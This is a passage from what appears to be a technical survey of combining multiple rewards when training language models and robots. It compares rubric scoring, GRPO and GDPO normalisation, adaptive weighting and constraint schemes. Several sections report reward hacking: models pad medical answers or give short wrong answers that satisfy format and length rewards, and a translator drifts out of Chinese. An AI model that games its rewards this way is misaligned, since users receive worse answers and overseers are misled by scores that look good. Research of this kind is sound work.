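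This risk may be smaller in practice. In one programming test, 64% of the programs from the untrained Qwen3-1.7B already met the auxiliary goal by exiting almost at once, and the method still selected correctness. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what people want. They also leave open what to do when several goals are primary.

### Credit that depends on another criterion

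A response can partly satisfy a rubric in many ways. A rubric is a list of criteria that a second language model, the judge, uses to check a response. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria for questions in medicine and science. Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a pitfall 0.9. The reward was the total weight of the criteria a response met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. A response could therefore more than make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting four optional ones.

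Gunjal and colleagues also had the judge read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked best overall. They say fixed weighted sums may be brittle, though they are easier to interpret.

Some criteria deserve credit only if a response also meets another one. Citing evidence is worth little if the facts are wrong, and leaving out a medical disclaimer is a fault only if the response gives medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, use the term false credit propagation for rewards or penalties that count even though the condition for them is absent. Their method, GEAR, has a language model map the dependencies among a rubric's criteria before training. It then adjusts the judge's score for each criterion:

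$$q_i = p_i \prod_j \big(q_j + (1-q_j)\,\lambda_{ij}\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, between 0 and 1, and $q_i$ is the adjusted score. The product runs over the criteria $j$ that $i$ depends on, and $\lambda_{ij}$ is the share of the credit that remains if criterion $j$ fails. $\lambda_{ij}$ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that determines whether the criterion applies. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

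Suppose the judge gives a response 0.9 for its use of evidence, and factual accuracy is a strong prerequisite. The table compares the credit for evidence under a plain sum, a hard gate with a pass mark of 0.5, and GEAR.

| Accuracy score | Plain sum | Hard gate | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

If the judge's accuracy score moves from 0.45 to 0.55, the hard gate restores all the credit at once, while GEAR's credit rises slightly.

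Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each rule and tested it on medical conversations, long-form writing and legal reasoning. The model averaged 66.4 with the plain sum, 64.0 with hard gating and 72.6 with GEAR. The three rules ranked in the same order for a Llama model. But Tu and colleagues found that hard gating did slightly better than soft gating on mathematical proofs. One possible reason is that the medical rubrics averaged about 11 criteria and 11 dependencies, so a noisy judge had many chances to close a gate by mistake.

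Lv and colleagues also had people label 300 cases. GEAR cut the average undeserved credit from 0.082 to 0.010 when the condition had failed. It kept 65% of the legitimate credit when the condition held, compared with 23% for hard gating.

A simpler alternative is to write the condition into the criterion, as in "cites evidence for claims that are accurate", and keep the plain sum. This raised the average across both models from 66.5 to 70.2, about half of GEAR's improvement. GEAR also needs an accurate map of the dependencies. When they were randomly rearranged, it did slightly worse than the plain sum on the medical test. In an audit of 180 dependencies, 91.7% were valid, but the audit couldn't measure how many others were missing.

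### Higher scores and worse answers

GEAR still adds up the adjusted scores, so a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another if neither depends on the other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how harmful this can be. It trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions using a weighted sum of rubric criteria. On the HealthBench benchmark, the model's score on rubrics like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria, written by doctors, for whether a response suits the particular user fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

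The trained model wrote about four times as much as the untrained model and often buried the important advice. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, it replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. Two other language models compared the answers without seeing any rubric. One picked the untrained model's answer in about two-thirds of pairs, and the other did so in 94%.

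The researchers showed that the incentive existed before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A paraphrase with the same meaning changed the reward by about one point, so the deletion had no clear effect. Designers can run this test on any rubric with little effort. It complements the four-cell count because it shows what a policy could gain by changing its behaviour.

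The researchers' own method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies, deciding on tests and telling the patient where to go next. A language model rewrites each group as a single description, which includes a clause that cancels the group's credit for a failure such as delaying urgent care. A response earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in that group, and the reward is the weighted sum of credit across groups.

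| Training reward | Appropriateness | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, responses 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One rating for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Shortening the responses barely helped, but combining the original criteria differently recovered between a third and two-fifths of the lost appropriateness, so the way the criteria were combined caused a substantial part of the loss. But none of these rewards kept appropriateness close to the untrained model's level, and ProRubric's answers were still about three times as long as that model's. ProRubric still adds its groups' scores together, so padding an answer can still raise the reward. A model trained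 without reinforcement learning, by imitating example responses from the same dataset, scored 66.3 on appropriateness, better than the untrained model.

The effect also depends on the subject. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

These results are a reason for caution about GEAR, because most of the evidence for it is rubric scores. Lv and colleagues also ran a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, and raters preferred GEAR's in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties. But the raters judged how well the responses fitted the rubric, not whether experts would consider them correct.

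### Hidden weights and lost patterns

The judge's scoring can also give a partial success more reward than the designer intended. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, study judges that give each criterion a continuous score for how confidently they would answer yes instead of no. The average gap between a judge's scores for success and failure is larger on some criteria than on others. If the gap is 30 on one criterion and 10 on another, the first has three times the influence even when the designer weights them equally.

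Equalising the gaps made the rankings worse, partly because stretching a small gap also magnifies the errors in that score. With one judge, the share of groups it ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though Fan and colleagues used the true labels to make the correction. They had more success with clipping, which limits how far any single criterion can separate two responses.

A sum also ignores which criteria a response met, so two responses can earn the same total even if one meets the hard criteria and the other the easy ones. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from exam scoring that estimates how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good responses from bad ones. The reward is the level of quality that best explains which criteria the response met and which it missed. Across four datasets,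 this raised the average share of criteria that Qwen3.5-4B met by 1.7 percentage points compared with a weighted sum, with one training run per method.

However, the method assumes that all the criteria reflect a single underlying quality. Meeting an extra criterion always raises the reward, so a response can earn credit even if it misses the most important one.

### When partial credit helps

Partial credit is most useful when joint success is rare. Verma describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on hard mathematics with a reward only for correct answers. On about 70% of its training steps, every attempt was wrong and the model learned nothing. Verma nearly cancelled the run, although the average reward on the other steps was 0.48.

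*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar drawback when ProRubric put all the criteria into a single group. In about two-thirds of the sets of responses to the same prompt, every response got the same reward. The model's appropriateness was no worse than with several groups, but its rubric score fell from 35.0 to 33.5. Giving partial credit within each group did about as well as all-or-nothing credit.

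Verma recommends giving partial credit only for getting closer to the right answer. When a model has to draw a box around an object in an image, the overlap between its box and the correct one is almost the goal itself, so it is hard to exploit. Word overlap with a correct answer is riskier, because a response can share many words with it and still be wrong. Credit for steps in a solution is safe only if each step can be checked independently.

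To be safe, a partial reward must be smallest when joint success is rare, which is also when the agent would benefit most from it. Suppose the best policy so far achieves joint success 1% of the time and otherwise meets neither goal, while another policy always meets exactly one. If the reward for joint success is 1, the partial reward would have to be below 0.01 to keep the first policy ahead. GRPO would still magnify that small reward in groups without a joint success, which would be nearly all of them.

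Choosing which outcomes to reward can therefore matter more than the size of the reward. TAG's half reward worked in the mathematics tests because a long correct answer was useful and a good starting point for a short one. A wet parcel at the right address is neither useful nor a good starting point for delivering a dry one. The parcel's owner would do better to use potential-based shaping to reward progress made while the parcel is dry, because the robot loses that reward if it fails.

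## When one objective crowds out the others

Overshadowing can happen even when the combined reward is right, so the remedy depends on whether the problem is in the learning or the reward. A designer who already has a better policy, perhaps from another training run, can score both policies under the reward as written. If the better policy scores higher, training failed to find it, and a different way of learning may help. If it scores lower, the problem is in the reward, which gives the worse policy a higher score, as the sum of the two parcel rewards does with Open road.

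### A reward that varies more

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a reward's influence depends on how much it varies between responses to the same prompt, not on whether it is usually around 1 or around 100. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai et al., 2025) proves that with unrelated rewards and very large groups, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 5^2}$, or about 5.1. The correlation is then 0.98 for the reward that varies more and 0.20 for the other, which therefore has little effect on the update.

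Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more, and text in other languages could score as very readable. Training raised the share of outputs that weren't in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%. When the researchers instead divided each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, the share after training was 5.6%. Leaving out the standard deviation altogether didn't help (70.7%), because the readability reward still varied more.

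Closing the loophole with a heavy penalty for non-Chinese text worked nearly as well as scaling the rewards separately. With the penalty, ordinary GRPO produced non-Chinese text only 1.2% of the time. A language model judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 74.0% for separately scaled rewards.

A reward can also vary a lot because it is noisy. In another test, Ichihara and colleagues gave an agent a choice of 50 actions and three rewards that favoured the same actions on average but had noise levels of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO mostly followed the noisiest reward and improved slowly or not at all on the two more reliable ones.

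Researchers sometimes blame reward scale for problems that have other causes. Young, Hossain and Roy (2023), in *Enhancing Robotic Navigation*, gave a simulated robot 2,500 for reaching its destination, −2,000 for a collision, and much smaller rewards and penalties at each step for things like speed and direction. Robots trained with three standard algorithms kept colliding. Young and colleagues argued that the large rewards had outweighed the small ones, but this can't fully explain the collisions, since the collision penalty was itself large. They proposed a reward vector as the solution but left testing it to future work.

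### A reward that is easier to earn

Rewards on the same scale can still be unequal if one is much easier to earn. With GRPO, a pass-fail reward teaches the model something only if a group contains both successes and failures. If each response succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of this in a group of $G$ responses is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

Suppose a model gets the format right half the time and the answer right 2% of the time. In groups of eight responses, the format reward provides a learning signal in 99% of groups, while the correctness reward provides one in only 15%. A goal that the model meets 98% of the time also provides a signal in only 15% of groups.

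Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, show that dividing each reward by its own standard deviation doesn't remove this imbalance. They measure the strength of a reward's signal by summing its squared advantages. After the division, every group with both successes and failures contributes the same amount, so a reward's total depends on how many such groups there are. In the example, format would supply about 6.6 times as much signal as correctness. Zheng and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the rarer signal by the square root of that ratio, about 2.6 here.

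When Zheng and colleagues trained models to call software tools, the models learned to choose the right tools before they learned the required format. One likely reason is that the reward for choosing tools gave partial credit, while the reward for format was all or nothing.

### Information lost in normalisation

When GRPO adds the rewards before normalising them, a response that earns two rewards may get no more credit than one that earns a single reward. Normalising each reward separately keeps the difference, as the table shows for a group of two responses, one of which earns nothing.

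| The other response earns | Totals | GRPO | Each reward normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward | 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| Both rewards | 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results. It then normalises the sums across the whole batch of prompts so that updates don't grow as the designer adds rewards.

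Normalising each reward separately can also give more credit for the harder goal. Suppose that in a group of eight responses, four earn only the format reward, one earns only the correctness reward and three earn nothing. GRPO gives the correct response and the four formatted ones the same advantage, 0.77. GDPO gives the correct response 1.65 and the formatted ones 0.62, because fewer responses earn the correctness reward.

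However, if every response earns exactly one of two rewards, the two sets of advantages cancel and GDPO provides no learning signal either. Liu and colleagues say GDPO would give non-zero advantages to three responses where two earn one reward and the third earns the other. With equal weights, though, their formula gives zero for all three.

Adding rewards before normalizing them can also magnify trivial differences. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that when rewards conflict, the standard deviation of their total can be close to zero. For example, two responses scoring (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.91) have totals of 1.00 and 1.01. GRPO turns this 0.01 gap into advantages of −1 and +1, while GDPO gives both responses 0.

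GDPO has the opposite problem when rewards rise and fall together. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that such rewards still reinforce each other after normalisation. If two of three rewards always agree and the third is unrelated, each of the first two has a correlation of 0.89 with the combined signal, while the third has only 0.45. A designer who adds a second measure of the same goal therefore unintentionally doubles that goal's weight.

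### Lock-in

Each of these causes can start an imbalance that reinforces itself. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The total rose because the combined reward for format and length increased from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The model's responses became much shorter, and many were wrong but met the format and length requirements.

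The fall in accuracy also makes recovery harder. Yuan and colleagues used groups of eight answers. If every question were equally difficult, the share of groups with both right and wrong answers would have fallen from 91% to 53% over those five steps. The few correct answers are also compared with a growing number of short wrong ones that already receive two-thirds of the maximum reward.

*Ray Interference* (2019) describes a general form of this trap. It arises when getting better at one part of a task both makes the agent worse at another and speeds up further learning on the part it already does well. Whichever part gets ahead then keeps improving while the others stall or get worse. The agent may eventually escape, but only after a long plateau.

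### How well separate normalisation works

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling, mathematics and programming. The table shows one result from each domain. The programming models received the length reward only if their code passed every test.

| Task and model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
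| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| CodeContests programming, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 47.3% | 63.2% | 65.8% |
| | Over the length limit | 83.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |

The AIME result is GDPO's largest gain over GRPO, but it only brings accuracy back to about where it was before training. With GDPO, the model still learned the easier reward first. In the mathematics runs on DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, both methods reached almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped. GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness, while GRPO's correctness began falling again after about 400 steps.

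Liu and colleagues added a third reward to the programming task, for code that runs without errors. Models trained with GDPO and GRPO then passed about the same share of tests, but the GDPO model produced fewer errors and fewer overlong responses. In the tool-calling task, they also tried GRPO without standard deviation normalization. That model reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format.

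Other researchers have had mixed results with GDPO. Zheng and colleagues confirmed the benefit for tool calling, where GDPO raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's format score from 81.0% to 97.1% and its accuracy from 48.5% to 50.4%. But in mathematics, GDPO was 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points less accurate than GRPO on all three models after 50 steps. Liu and colleagues trained for 500 steps, and some of GDPO's advantage appeared only late in training.

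The largest gain comes from image captioning. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained a model with continuous rewards for accuracy, completeness and good writing. Normalising each reward separately raised the model's score on a test of accurate and complete captions from 43.3 before training to 52.0. Adding the rewards before normalising them lowered it to 38.0.

In contrast, Verma tried four versions of GDPO on a search agent, and *What Broke & Why* reports that none beat a simpler reward that made the secondary goals depend on correctness. This is weak evidence against the method, because one version crashed or was unstable and another ran out of memory. But Verma's diagnosis of the first version, which had five rewards, is plausible. If five rewards are unrelated and have equal influence, each has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, with the combined signal.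 Correctness then has no more influence than any minor goal, and per-reward normalisation can still end in collapse.

### Making the easy reward conditional

A designer who cares most about correctness might reduce the weight on length. When Liu and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1-7B, reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always in the expected direction. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

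They had more success with a gate that gives the length reward only to correct answers. With GRPO, this is equivalent to trust-anchored gating with $\lambda = 1$, since the only difference is that every reward is twice as large. The table shows the results on AIME.

| Training | Accuracy | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
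| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate with GDPO was the only combination that made the model more accurate than before training. Some of the gain probably came from longer responses, since many more responses exceeded the length limit. The weights were also more useful with the gate, because reducing the length weight now steadily increased the share of overlong responses.

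The gate removes the cause of the spiral because a short wrong answer receives no reward. But like other gates, it works best when the model already gets some answers right.

Ye and colleagues used a gate in the other direction, giving the reward for good writing only if a caption was between half and twice as long as a reference caption. Without any control on length, the model wrote shorter captions than before training, apparently because short captions contain fewer mistakes. An upper limit alone didn't prevent this.

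### Weights that adapt during training

Yuan and colleagues kept the separate rewards but changed their weights as training went on. Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), gives more weight to a reward that is low compared with the others, unstable or no longer improving. With $K$ rewards and the default settings, the weight on reward $i$ is

$$w_i = K\,\frac{U_i}{\sum_j U_j}, \qquad U_i = \ln\!\big(1 + e^{5(\bar\mu - \mu_i)}\big) \times \Big(1 + \frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\Big) \times \ln\!\big(1 + e^{-5\Delta_i}\big)$$

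Here $\mu_i$ is a running average of the reward, $\bar\mu$ is the mean of $\mu_i$ across all rewards, $\sigma_i$ is the reward's standard deviation and $\Delta_i$ is the latest change in $\mu_i$. The three factors measure shortfall, instability and lack of progress.

Suppose accuracy has fallen to 0.09, format and length are both at 0.94, and none is changing. If all three rewards are pass-fail, the weights are about 2.87 for accuracy and 0.06 for each of the others. A correct answer that fails on format and length now earns 2.87, while a wrong answer that passes on both earns 0.13. With equal weights, the correct answer would earn 1 and the wrong answer 2.

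For a pass-fail reward, the instability factor partly repeats the shortfall factor, because $\sigma_i/\mu_i = \sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ is high whenever the success rate $p$ is low. Even so, removing any one of the three factors reduced average accuracy by 3.6 to 4.5 percentage points.

On Qwen3-4B, AMRP raised average accuracy across three mathematics tests from 37.5% with fixed weights to 60.7%. The untrained model had scored 55.9%, so training with fixed weights had made it much worse at mathematics. But compared with fixed weights, AMRP lowered the format score from 94.4 to 70.2 and the length score from 94.2 to 69.3, so the plain average of all three scores fell.

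| Test | Accuracy, fixed weights | Accuracy, AMRP | Average of all three scores, fixed weights | Average of all three scores, AMRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 72.0 | 86.6 | 88.4 | 90.8 |
| AMC | 33.8 | 63.6 | 73.2 | 70.6 |
| AIME | 6.8 | 32.0 | 64.6 | 38.8 |
| Mean | 37.5 | 60.7 | 75.4 | 66.8 |

The last two columns show that the kind of failure differed by test. On MATH-500, the easiest test, the AMRP model scored higher even under the original equal weights, so training with fixed weights had missed a better policy. On AIME, it scored far lower under those weights. Hard problems need long solutions, which often ran into the length limit before the model could finish and close the required tags. A short wrong answer was therefore the better choice under equal weights, and AMRP helped on AIME by changing what the model was trained to maximize.

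Training with fixed weights that favoured accuracy two to one over each of the other goals produced only 45.9% accuracy. Under those weights, a short, formatted, wrong answer still earned as much as a correct answer that failed on both other goals. When Yuan and colleagues used the weights only as a starting point for AMRP, accuracy rose to 57.4%.

Accuracy also depended on the algorithm. With fixed equal weights, it averaged 52.5% with GDPO and 54.3% with PPO, but only 37.5% with GRPO. AMRP raised the GDPO average to 57.2% and the PPO average to 57.8%. AMRP was more accurate with plain GRPO than with GDPO, although Yuan and colleagues describe AMRP and GDPO as complementary.

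Improving accuracy didn't always hurt performance on other goals. When Llama-3.1-8B answered questions with citations, AMRP raised correctness from 37.4 to 65.7 and citation quality from 81.0 to 85.4. In open-ended conversation, where the rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence tended to rise together, AMRP improved Llama's overall score by only about half a point.

### Discounting goals that are nearly met

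Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use a simpler rule that they call saturation-aware reweighting. It starts with GDPO's separate advantages and multiplies each by

$$w_k\,(1 - s_k)^\gamma$$

where $w_k$ is the designer's weight and $s_k$ is how close the average reward is to its maximum, from 0 to 1. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how strongly the rule discounts a goal that is nearly met. With $\gamma = 0$, the method is ordinary GDPO.

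To see why this can matter, suppose that in a group of eight responses, three are correct and short, one is correct but too long, and four are wrong but short. If the whole batch has the same proportions, $s$ is 0.5 for correctness and 0.875 for length. The table gives the advantages before the final normalisation, which doesn't change their signs.

| Response | GRPO | GDPO | Saturation-aware, $\gamma = 0.75$ |
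|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1.29 | 1.38 | 0.67 |
| Correct but too long | −0.77 | −1.65 | 0.04 |
| Wrong but short | −0.77 | −0.62 | −0.52 |

GRPO treats the long correct answer and the short wrong ones alike. GDPO penalises the long correct answer more, because breaking a rule that nearly every other response follows counts as a large deviation. The saturation-aware rule reduces that penalty, and the long correct answer's advantage becomes positive once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.70.

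Wang and colleagues compared their method with GDPO on five mathematics tests in each of three set-ups. Their method was more accurate in 12 of the 15 comparisons. It also produced more overlong responses in 10, though never more than 1.7%. In a separate experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, average accuracy over four tests was 47.8% before training, 33.2% with GRPO, 42.6% with GDPO and 49.9% with the new method. The new method was the only one of the seven tested that beat the original model on average, and its responses were less than half as long. But its accuracy on AIME fell from 50.0% to 28.3%.

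The rule sets no minimum weight, so once the model has nearly met a goal, performance on that goal can slip before its weight recovers. The rule also assumes the model can reach the maximum reward. If errors in a format checker keep the average format reward at 0.6 however well the model does, the rule will keep giving format a substantial weight. Wang and colleagues found that errors in the length reward affected their results.

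The correction from Zheng and colleagues instead strengthens the signal for a goal that is nearly met. In the group of eight above, it would multiply the length signal by about 1.2, whereas the saturation-aware rule with $\gamma = 0.75$ cuts it to about a third of its strength relative to correctness. Zheng and colleagues wanted the model to keep almost every response within the limit, and their correction got Qwen3-4B to 99% compliance in 59 to 66 steps, compared with 111 for GDPO. Their approach suits a limit that the model must almost never break, while saturation-aware reweighting suits a preference that can give way to correctness. Other methods leave the rewards alone and adjust the gradients for the separate goals when they conflict.

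### Learning the task first

A designer can also introduce the goals one at a time. Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, divide a robot's rewards into those for doing the task and those for how it behaves, such as moving smoothly or saving energy. The combined reward is

$$r = (1-w)\, r_{\text{task}} + w\, r_{\text{behaviour}}$$

Training starts with $w = 0$. Once the task reward stops improving, $w$ rises to its final value over 200,000 steps. The robot stores both rewards separately for everything it has tried, so it can recalculate the total with the new weight and keep learning from old experience.

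On four simulated robot-arm tasks with a final weight of 0.25, the average success rate was 62.1% when the robot trained on the full reward from the start and 97.6% when it trained in two stages. For a mobile robot, two-stage training raised the average over several weights from 52.4% to 65.8%. In one task, where the robot has to spin an object with its finger, it learned nothing when trained on the full reward but was nearly perfect when trained in two stages. A penalty for sudden movements probably discourages a robot from trying things before it has learned what works.

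Unlike AMRP, this method ends with the same reward function as ordinary training, so it is a fairer test of whether the learning was at fault. On the robot-arm tasks, the average combined reward rose from 0.282 to 0.349 along with the success rate, so ordinary training had missed a better policy. On the mobile robot, with one of the two learning algorithms, two-stage training reached the destination at least as often but earned slightly less reward, because ordinary training collected more by making smaller movements. In that case, the problem lay in the reward function. On the robot-arm tasks, a weight of 0.75 reduced success to almost zero with either method.

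Exactly when the switch happened mattered little, as long as the robot had enough time to learn the task first. Switching after 250,000 steps was too early for the best results, but still better than using the full reward from the start.

A curriculum is riskier when the goals are coupled, because the best way to meet the first goal alone may be wrong for meeting both. A parcel robot that trained only on delivery would learn to take Open road, and would then have to give up a route that works 95% of the time to learn one that works 40% of the time. The designer would do better to start with light rain, so the robot can practise delivering dry parcels from the beginning.

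### Warning signs

The total reward can rise throughout a collapse, so a designer needs a separate curve for each objective. In the run by Yuan and colleagues, accuracy fell by almost two-thirds in five steps, so checking every 50 steps would have caught the drop too late. A dip alone doesn't prove that the model is stuck, since correctness also dipped early in the GDPO runs and then recovered. The untrained model's score is a useful reference point, because a model can appear to recover while still scoring worse than when it started.

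The problem often shows up in response length before anyone reads the responses. A sudden drop suggests that the model has stopped working through problems. The maximum length is worth tracking as well as the average. In the GRPO run that deteriorated after 400 steps, the length reward stayed nearly perfect while the longest response in each batch grew sharply.

The most direct signs are the share of responses that succeed on the hard objective and the share of groups that contain both successes and failures. The second is ambiguous by itself because it is low both when the model nearly always fails and when it nearly always succeeds. Yuan and colleagues also track the share of responses that are wrong but earn full marks for format and length.

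When successes become rare, larger groups can preserve some of the learning signal. At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight has both a success and a failure 8% of the time, and a group of 32 does so 28% of the time. When Zheng and colleagues varied the group size but kept the total at 2,048 responses per step, models learned the format sooner with larger groups. But each step then covers fewer prompts, and no group size helps with a problem the model never solves.

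## How multi-objective learning schemes compare

A designer can keep the rewards separate, rather than combining them into a single number, and give the agent a rule for trading them off. Some rules, such as putting one objective first, change which policy counts as best. Others change only how the agent learns, or leave the choice of policy until after training. Most of these rules can lead to the wrong policy for the parcel because they depend only on the average for each objective. Many lead to the right one if the designer adds joint success as a separate objective.

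### Priorities and thresholds

Under strict priority, the agent maximises the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. Researchers also call this lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter and then the second. The robot takes Open road if delivery comes first and stays in the depot if dryness does.

Strict priority suits a designer who would never give up any of the first objective for any amount of the second. Few designers want that, because a route that delivered 95.1% of parcels, all soaked, would rank above one that delivered 95.0%, all dry. The second objective may also have almost no influence, since it only breaks ties, and exact ties are rare when an agent estimates its returns from experience.

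A threshold makes the rule less extreme. The designer sets a minimum for one objective, and the agent maximises another among the policies that meet it. If at least 40% of parcels must stay dry, Open road fails, and Covered route beats Wait because it delivers more. But the result depends on the threshold. At 41%, only Wait passes, and at 10% or below, Open road passes and wins. A small estimation error can also change the result. Covered route only just passes at 40%, so an agent that estimated the route's dryness rate at 39% would choose Wait.

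Thresholds suit objectives with a natural level of "good enough", such as a legal limit or a deadline.

### Constraints with Lagrange multipliers

A constraint also sets a minimum for an objective, but the usual way to enforce it is to adjust a weight during training. To deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping at least half of them dry, the agent maximises

$$\text{delivery rate} + \lambda\,(\text{dryness rate} - 0.5)$$

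where $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, acts as a price on wet parcels. After each round of training, the algorithm updates the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(0.5 - \text{dryness rate})\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. The weight rises when fewer than half the parcels stay dry and falls when more than half do. The designer only has to choose a limit with a clear meaning, and the algorithm searches for the weight that enforces it.

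For any fixed $\lambda$, though, the robot is maximising a weighted sum, so Covered route is never the best policy. Wait and Open road tie when $\lambda$ is about 1.06. Suppose the robot learns the best policy for each $\lambda$. Below 1.06, it takes Open road and keeps only 10% of parcels dry, so $\lambda$ rises by $0.4\eta$. Above 1.06, it waits and keeps every parcel dry, so $\lambda$ falls by $0.5\eta$. The robot therefore switches back and forth between the two policies, spending about five rounds in nine on Open road. Averaged over training, half of the parcels stay dry, as the designer asked, but only 5.6% arrive dry. After training, the robot may follow whichever policy it had in the last round.

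Constraints suit limits that really do apply to an average, such as a monthly energy budget or the accident rate across a fleet.

### Maximin and soft maximin

Maximin maximises the lowest of the objectives' scores. Covered route has the highest minimum of the two averages among the three parcel policies, but a mix of Wait and Open road has a higher minimum than Covered route.

Maximin suits objectives that represent people with equal claims, or needs such as food and water, where a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of the other. The scores must share a common range.

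Soft maximin also gives some credit for improving objectives other than the lowest. It applies a function that flattens out as the score rises, then adds the results. One version is

$$-e^{-\beta x_1} - e^{-\beta x_2}$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the averages and a larger $\beta$ puts more emphasis on the lower one. With $\beta = 1$, Open road still has the highest score of the three parcel policies. Covered route takes over when $\beta$ is above about 1.5.

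The exponential can flatten too quickly. With $\beta = 1$, its slope is 1 at a score of 0 but only 0.05 at a score of 3, so the agent gains little from improving an objective that already scores well. A designer can keep the exponential for negative scores and use $\log(1+x)$ for positive ones. The slope at 3 is then 0.25, and losses still count for more than gains.

Here too, it matters whether the rule is applied to averages or to each trip. On a single trip, the lower of the two rewards is 1 only if the parcel arrives dry, so maximin within each trip always favours Covered route. The soft version above favours Open road, because with pass-fail rewards it reduces to a weighted sum, as does adding log-sigmoid scores.

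### Reconciling the gradients

An agent with separate rewards can also calculate a separate gradient for each objective, which is the direction of parameter change that would raise that objective fastest. Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, because a small step along one then lowers the other objective. Projection removes the part of a gradient that causes the conflict:

$$g_2' = g_2 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1 \rVert^2}\, g_1$$

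For example, if $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$, then $g_2' = (0, 1)$. The second objective still changes the policy but no longer undoes progress on the first. A designer who cares more about the first objective can project only the second gradient. If the objectives are equally important, the usual method projects each gradient against the other and adds the results.

Projecting the gradients doesn't help in the parcel example. If the robot starts by choosing each of the three policies equally often, it averages 0.45 on delivery and 0.50 on dryness. Covered route scores 0.40 on both, which is below average, so both gradients make it less likely, as does any positively weighted combination of them. With small enough steps, the projected update lowers neither average, so Covered route stays below average and keeps losing probability. The robot ends up close to an even mix of Wait and Open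 road.

### The schemes on the parcel example

The table shows what each scheme chooses when the robot must follow one policy on every trip and when it may pick between policies at random before each trip. Percentages in brackets are joint success rates.

| Scheme | One policy | Mixing allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority, delivery first | Open road (10%) | Open road (10%) |
| Strict priority, dryness first | Wait (0%) | Wait (0%) |
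| Dryness of at least 0.4, then delivery | Covered route (40%) | 67% Open road, 33% Wait (6.7%) |
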